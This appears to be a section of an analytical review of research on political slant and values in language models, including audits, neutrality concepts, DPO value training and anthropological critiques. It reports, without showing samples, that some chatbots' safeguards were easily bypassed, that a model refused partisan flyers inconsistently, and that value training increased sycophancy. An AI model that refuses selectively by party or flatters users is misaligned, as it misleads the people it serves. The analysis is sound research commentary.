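Another option is to let readers decide. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They then showed Americans anonymous answers side by side and asked which way each one leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. (The Post later reused these questions with a shorter word limit.)

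Asking people from both parties to rate the answers helps to separate a slant in the answers from a slant in the reader. If the two groups had disagreed about the direction of the slant, their ratings would have revealed little about the models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

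The ranking of companies partly matches the Post's. Readers perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, but they rated DeepSeek's models as close to neutral and xAI's as the second most left-leaning. A year later, the Post found that DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided as OpenAI's, while xAI's Grok gave the most right-leaning answers. The companies had released new models in the meantime, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the method.

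Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and people trusted those answers more. The slant is therefore at least partly a default that a company could change with a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

Readers' perceptions are a limited standard because, as Hall points out, readers can see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased. Most of the questions in this study depend on values, so this was less of a problem than it would be for factual questions, such as what causes climate change.

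### Four meanings of neutrality

These audits rely on at least four ideas of what a neutral model would do. These ideas can require different answers even to a simple question, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty.

| Meaning | Neutral answer to the question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | The user gets no help |
| Balance | The best arguments for both sides | Someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides |
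| Matching public opinion | One that reflects how Americans are divided, with a majority in favour of the penalty | The answer depends on which public, and when |
| Accuracy | The evidence on matters such as deterrence and wrongful convictions | Evidence doesn't determine how much weight each consideration deserves |

Refusal is the easiest form of neutrality to achieve. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer two political quizzes, while most of the other chatbots had safeguards that were easy to get around. A model that refuses everything political doesn't favour a side, but it can't help someone write to their representative. Refusing only some requests can be partisan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told the Oversight Board's testers that it would not write flyers against any political leader, yet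 it wrote them against Trump every time.

Most readers in the perceived-slant study preferred balanced answers, which suit questions on which people agree about the facts but not the values. Balance works less well when one side has a very weak case. When the Post asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Google's model offered an argument in favor. The Post coded this answer as more neutral than the others, though many people would think worse of the model for giving it. Hall also warns that consistently neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

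Matching public opinion gives researchers a reference point they can measure, which is an advantage over deciding case by case which arguments deserve consideration. But a single answer can't represent a divided population, and public opinion changes. A model that matched American views on tariffs would have to change its position whenever a party's voters changed theirs, even if the evidence about tariffs stayed the same.

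Accuracy matters most when a question has a factual answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A wrong polling date can harm a voter more than a slight political slant, and an audit that counts only left-leaning and right-leaning arguments would not detect that error.

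Accuracy can also conflict with balance. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues, who found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. The training data for truthfulness may have contained political assumptions, or the correct answers to some contested questions may happen to favour one party. Researchers have to examine each question separately to tell which explanation is right, because a single political score can't distinguish between them.

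### What the US government asks of suppliers

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI in federal contracts. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the order demands both "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Suppliers therefore have to provide both accuracy and something closer to balance, even where the two conflict. The order covers the models that federal agencies buy, not the chatbots that companies offer the public.

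The order mostly accepts documentation as evidence. It lets suppliers be open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. In December 2025, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget asked agencies to obtain, at a minimum, the supplier's acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests.

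Such documents let an agency see what a company intended and how it tested the model, but the company is still largely free to choose a favourable test. OpenAI could submit an evaluation in which its models score close to zero for bias. A competitor could answer with the Post's finding that 80% of an OpenAI model's answers were exclusively left-leaning. To decide between these results, an agency would have to test the model on the work it plans to use it for, such as summarising public comments on a proposed rule, and check whether the summaries represent supporters and opponents equally accurately.

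## Values in training data, working practice and material conditions

Audits of a model's answers show little about where its values came from or what happens when people act on the answers. If researchers could identify values in the training data, they could catch some problems before training a model. And if the meaning of a value depends on the workplace where people try to put it into practice, a score for "care" or "efficiency" may mean little by itself.

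### Labelling the data used for human feedback

Much of the data for training on human feedback consists of pairs of replies to the same message, one of which a rater preferred. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to identify the values in such datasets. They searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and technology studies for "human value", assigned each paper a value based on its main theme, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then used the categories to label 6,501 items from a dataset published by Anthropic. In a trial on 200 items, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

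The researchers trained a small language model on these labels and used it to classify all of Anthropic's dataset and two others: OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which contains questions and answers, and Alpaca GPT-4, which contains instructions and replies. The table shows the results for three of the seven categories.

| Data | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
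| Anthropic, chosen replies | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected replies | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent civic and prosocial values, and they are most concerned about models used in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. But a collection of factual questions will naturally contain little about justice. The smallest figures are also unreliable, because justice and rights make up only about eight of the 19,578 WebGPT items, and only 84% of the classifier's labels were correct when people checked 500 of them.

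The labels also don't show whether a reply supports a value, because each item has one label that covers both the user's message and the reply. When a user asked how to buy a slave, the model replied, "Are you sure you want to do that?", and the researchers labelled the exchange as justice and rights. In another exchange, the user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the model suggested redefining what a woman is. The researchers labelled this exchange as civility and tolerance, even though they considered the reply unethical.

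This limits what the audit can predict about training, which depends on how the two replies differ. For example, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to increase

log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)],

where p is the probability the model now gives a reply and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. Pairs whose replies express the same values therefore do little to change a model's own, as Bhatia and colleagues suggested. In Anthropic's dataset, the shares for chosen and rejected replies differ by at most 0.13 percentage points in the three categories. Either the raters' choices hardly favoured any of these values, or the labels mostly reflect the topic, which both replies share.

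The classifier may also have missed real differences. It read at most 128 tokens of each item, and the two conversations in a pair from Anthropic's dataset are usually identical until the last reply. If the software cut off the end of longer conversations, as such software does by default, the classifier would have received the same text for both conversations in many pairs. A better audit would label each reply separately and count the pairs in which only one reply expresses a value.

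### What training for one value does to others

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used pairs like these to train models. They combined four preference datasets and had a small Mistral model list the values in each reply, using the prompt from *Values in the Wild*. For each of 15 values, they kept only the pairs in which one reply expressed the value and the other did not. If the original rater had rejected the reply with the value, they swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels so that training always rewarded the value.

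They then trained eight open models with DPO, separately for each value, and gave them 6,360 writing requests from IssueBench. In some tests, they also told the model in the system prompt to express the value. The table shows how often replies expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values, for five of the models.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
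| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

Training models for one value also affected others. Models trained for creativity often expressed innovation, and models trained for justice often expressed fairness, though the values in each pair are nearly synonyms. Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models trained for empathy, honesty or privacy refused more often than the original models, and models trained for violence or deception refused less often. Surprisingly, training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did.

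All 15 values also made the models use more empathetic language and validate users more. Arora and colleagues see this as a sign of increased sycophancy. A company that trained a model to be open-minded might therefore also make it more encouraging about bad business plans.

However, these side effects were measured in models that had both the training and the prompt. In the instruction-tuned models, training alone raised the target value by less than two percentage points, so the prompt may have caused most of the side effects too. An effect shared by all 15 values may also have little connection to any particular value. The original raters had rejected the rewarded reply in 53% of the empathy pairs and 64% of the violence pairs, so the models were also learning from replies that raters had considered worse. Comparing these models with models trained on random pairs, with the same share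 of preferences swapped, would help to separate these causes.

The measurements of the values are also uneven. Human annotators recognised the target value in 99% of the violence examples they checked but only 38% of the empathy examples, perhaps because people expect empathy from a chatbot and don't notice it. The Mistral model that selected the training data also labelled the results, so any error in how it identified empathy would have affected both. The test requests were about political issues, which are more likely to bring out some values than others. With the default training setting, justice appeared in about half of the replies after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758.

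### The case against abstract lists

Both studies treat a value as a label that means much the same wherever it appears. Anthropologists have long objected to describing people this way. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) explains the objection with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A quick contraction of the eyelid could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of someone else's wink. A *thin description* records only the contraction, while a *thick description* also includes the intentions and social conventions that determine which of the three it is.

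The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied the idea to cockfights in Bali. Men sometimes bet a large part of their annual income at even odds on a bird that was clearly weaker. A researcher who inferred their values from their choices might conclude that they valued risk or were bad at judging birds. In Geertz's account, the men bet out of loyalty and to save face, and winning money mattered much less.

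The argument against lists of values is that they can misrepresent whether people agree, as well as leave out detail. Two people who both value "care" can want opposite things if one thinks a patient needs more time with a nurse and the other thinks the patient needs a shorter wait. A score for care treats them as agreeing. People who want the same thing can also describe it with different values, so a list makes them look further apart than they are. If the missing details determine what people would accept as a good outcome, adding more values to the list or measuring them more precisely won't solve the problem.

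Optimising for a simple measure can also change what people value. Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes people whose rich and subtle values give way to simplified ones, usually expressed as numbers. Someone who takes up walking for their health may end up caring mainly about their step count. Schmer-Galunder compares AI to eighteenth-century German forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees in rows to make forests easier to measure and more profitable. Output rose at first, but without undergrowth and the animals that lived in it, the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms.

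These comparisons show how optimising for a measure can go wrong, but they don't show that measuring is always harmful. Someone can count their steps for a week, learn that they hardly walk, and still care about their health. The danger is greatest when a company trains a model to raise a score and then uses the same score as evidence that the model's values have improved.

### Counting definitions in alignment research

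Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common thin accounts of value are in research on aligning AI with human values. Of the 94 papers they examined, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they referred to. The researchers classified 66% of the accounts as thin and 3% as thick.

Replacing values with preferences discards the reasons for a choice. Suppose a rater prefers a reply that points out a missing cost in a business plan. The rater may care about accuracy, dislike flattery, or want a shorter answer. The dataset records the same preference in each case, but these reasons would lead to different choices in other situations.

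How Smart and colleagues chose the papers partly explains why so many rely on preferences. They started with four highly cited papers that helped establish training on human preferences or feedback, and collected 576 papers that cited them. They then ranked these by citations and kept 94 that discussed value alignment more than in passing. Philosophers or anthropologists who write about values have less reason to cite the four starting papers, so the percentages describe an influential line of technical research better than they describe the whole field.

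The figure for thick descriptions is also the least certain of the four. Two annotators read each paper, but they agreed on whether its account was thin or thick only 52.8% of the time. If the remaining 31% of accounts were marked "not applicable", two people assigning the three labels at random in those proportions would agree about as often, since 0.66² + 0.03² + 0.31² is 0.53. Measures that correct for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, put the agreement between 0.06 and 0.24. Annotators agreed much more often, 85.5% of the time, on whether a paper used preferences or principles. (Smart and colleagues give an overall average of about 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average 70%.)

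Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were hard to reduce to two or three answers, and point out that annotators with different backgrounds are not interchangeable. Their study thus had the same difficulty as the research they criticise. Still, annotators rarely considered an account thick, so better agreement would probably not show that thick descriptions are common in these papers.

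### Embedded values and co-production

Some scholars of technology hold that technology and society shape each other, a view called *co-production*. On this view, the values people see in an AI system come from its code, the people and organisations around it, and the meaning people give to its effects. Engineers, by contrast, often talk about "embedding" values in AI, as if a value were a component that works the same way everywhere once installed.

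Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering that was meant to be gender-neutral, but a social network showed it to fewer women than men. The network auctioned advertising space, and advertisers of consumer products were willing to pay more to reach young women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more. This could happen without anyone writing a preference for men into the code, and the same code could have produced a different result with different bidders.

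Technology also influences values. *The Social Life of Algorithmic Values* examines how, in the Salvadoran town of El Zonte, values promoted in the design of algorithms spread into everyday practices that don't involve algorithms.

Co-production is a good objection to the idea that a value stays fixed once engineers have put it into a model, but a weaker one to the claim that training affects values. Bhatia and colleagues shifted a model's answers on immigration by changing only its fine-tuning data, so the model itself clearly matters. But a tendency to give encouraging answers may help a nervous student and hurt someone about to invest their savings. Researchers can measure this tendency in a model, but they have to study people using the model to learn its effects.

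### Researchers' diaries of misalignment

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, they kept diaries of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, how the response was wrong, what they did about it and whether that worked. In workshops lasting about three hours, they then discussed why these moments mattered and which values were at risk. The organisers deliberately didn't give them a list of values.

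One participant asked for publications about movements against slavery, and most of the results were about the United States. Another, a researcher who had planned a study of people's experiences of mental illness, asked what to do if interviewees became distressed. The model suggested that excluding people in crisis didn't fit with studying lived experience. A labeller might record "inclusion" or "respect for lived experience" for that reply, but the researcher thought the advice was ethically wrong, because caring for interviewees in this study meant not interviewing them during a crisis.

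The participants mentioned scientific integrity and reliability most often, but some raised concerns from their own lives or disciplines, such as sustainability. One group discussed the trade-off between reliability and sustainability. Participants also proposed changes to the software, such as a map showing which countries an answer draws on and a daily limit on use.

Some people saw not using a model as a way to act on their values. Methods that label conversations can't detect this choice, because it leaves no conversation to label. If everyone who cared strongly about sustainability stopped using a chatbot, sustainability would appear less often in its logs, and researchers might conclude that its users cared less about sustainability.

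The study is too small to show how common these problems are, and Arzberger and colleagues found the participants through their own academic networks. The diaries asked specifically for misalignments, although a few participants reported none. The study also defined misalignment very broadly, so that it included fabricated references. Almost everyone wants references to be real, so fabricating them shows a model's unreliability more than a conflict of values. The advice about distressed participants is stronger evidence for the argument against lists, because a general description of the reply would miss why it was wrong.

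### How money, time and staff change what a value means

Values can also lose their meaning when organisations try to apply them. In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues draw on ethnographic studies from five European countries, in which researchers observe people in their own settings. They argue that appeals to values such as privacy and equality can backfire when those values become disconnected from local circumstances, from the people who have to put them into practice, or from other values. They name five resulting problems: value narrowing, tickboxing, pushing, mismatch and projection.

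*Shared Values/Conflicting Logics* reports a related problem from fieldwork at an American-style benefits office, where staff assess online applications for food and medical assistance. Tensions there arose because people acted on the same value differently, not because they held different values. For example, two workers who both value fairness might disagree about an incomplete application: one might reject it so that every applicant faces the same rule, while the other might phone the applicant, who may not have understood the form.

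*Algorithmic configurations in caring arrangements* analyses blog posts about the development of Omaolo, a Finnish online platform for health and social services. Some posts described it as a "service engine" that would standardise services and save money. Others described it as a "treatment facilitator" that would help professionals meet individual patients' needs. Budgets can affect which of these the platform becomes in practice.

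Suppose a clinic's nurses have 40 hours a week to speak to 160 patients, or 15 minutes each. An online system then takes over 40 of the patients. If the clinic keeps all its nurses, the other 120 patients get 20 minutes each. If it cuts the nurses' hours to 30, those patients still get 15 minutes and the clinic saves ten hours of pay. The system could send identical messages in both cases, and they would score the same for the care or efficiency they express, even though efficiency gives patients more care in the first case and only saves money in the second.

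Pay and working conditions can also affect the training data. If a company pays raters 40 cents per comparison, a rater who judges each pair in one minute earns $24 an hour, while one who takes four minutes to check the facts earns $6. The instructions may put accuracy first, but raters earn more if they skip the fact check and choose whichever reply sounds better. The same raters, given the same instructions, could choose differently if they were paid by the hour.

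It also matters who the raters are. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers acknowledging that an early method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Many papers don't state the size of their rater pool, which makes it harder to judge whose preferences they use, but Smart and colleagues' figures on this are inconsistent. They report that only 29 of the 94 papers stated the size, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the other 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the 94 in total.

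Some of the papers justify replacing human raters with models on the grounds that people are too expensive or too slow. A budget can therefore determine whether people have any direct say in which replies training rewards. Even when a company employs people to think about values, they may lack the power to act on their conclusions. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) lists obstacles that earlier studies found in software companies, including weak organisational support, business priorities and lack of recognition for the work.

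None of this research measures how much a change in pay, staffing or budget would change a model's expressed values. The clinic and the pay rates are only illustrations. Researchers could test the effect of pay fairly simply by paying randomly assigned groups of raters in different ways, training a model on each group's choices and comparing the models.

### What local studies cannot do

The main difficulty with thick descriptions is practical. Schmer-Galunder notes that anthropological fieldwork usually takes one to three years and calls it an impractical alternative for AI alignment. By the time a study ended, most users would have switched to a newer model. People also use chatbots for far more kinds of work than ethnographers could observe.

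Local studies are hard to compare as well. If ethnographers found that "care" meant different things in a Finnish clinic and a Danish one, the difference could come from the clinics or from the ethnographers. Arzberger and colleagues chose not to calculate how often their two analysts agreed, because they wanted to preserve different interpretations. This is reasonable for exploring what people mean, but it makes the results harder to check than those of even a flawed questionnaire. A thin list of values can also reveal broad patterns, such as Claude's greater warmth in Hindi, that nobody would notice by observing a single workplace.

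Knowing what a practice means to people also isn't enough to decide whether a model should support it. Women could not take part in the cockfights Geertz described. A thick description can explain how this exclusion fitted into community life, but a woman who objected to it might reasonably appeal to equality as a general value. General values are useful partly because people can use them to criticise local customs.

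Some researchers are looking for ways to compare cases without losing the detail. In *Finding the value of values*, Scharlach argues that studies need to go beyond ethnography and connect everyday practices with policy debates and ideas about the future. The University of Helsinki describes a research team called Maps that uses digital methods to find references to values in large text collections and aims to develop ways of comparing case studies. But text may not reveal much about practice. The benefits workers could all write "fairness" in their reports and still each handle the incomplete application differently.

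### Moral graphs and thick models of value

Moral graph elicitation is a more structured attempt to bridge the gap. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot asks people how a model should respond in a particular situation and what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, then summarises each person's answer on a card. For the business plan, one card might be about encouraging someone's ambition, and another about noticing what they could lose and whether they understand the risk.

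Other participants read stories about someone who moves from acting on one card to acting on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If many participants think someone who moves from encouragement to noticing the risk has become wiser in this situation, the graph gets an arrow from the encouragement card to the risk card. The arrows can differ in another situation. For a hobbyist who is risking nothing, participants might consider encouragement the wiser value.

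Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest.

The cards are much more specific than entries on Schwartz's list, and other researchers can repeat the procedure in another country or a year later. But people may feel well represented by a well-written card that leaves out something important, so their approval isn't evidence that the card is accurate. The chatbot's questions can also influence the answers. The interview records what a nurse says she pays attention to, but with 15 minutes per patient she may have to ignore much of it. The paper covers collecting and combining values but leaves training a model on them to later work, so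 it doesn't show whether the graph would improve a model's behaviour.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the idea further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They call for "thick models of value", structured representations that separate lasting values from passing preferences and include the social setting of people's choices. They also argue that aligning AI systems isn't enough if the institutions using them have harmful goals, which fits the clinic example. The proposal is mainly a research agenda. A structured model is also still thinner than Geertz's thick description, because someone has to decide in advance what it will include.

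Researchers could test whether a thick model predicts something that a list of values does not. They could ask nurses at several clinics to judge the same AI-written advice, then use two models to predict their judgements. The first would use only how highly each nurse rates care and efficiency. The second would also use how many patients the nurse sees, what happens to any time saved, and what the nurse looks for when deciding whether someone needs help. If the second model predicted judgements better at clinics that were not used to build either model, the extra detail would be worth collecting.
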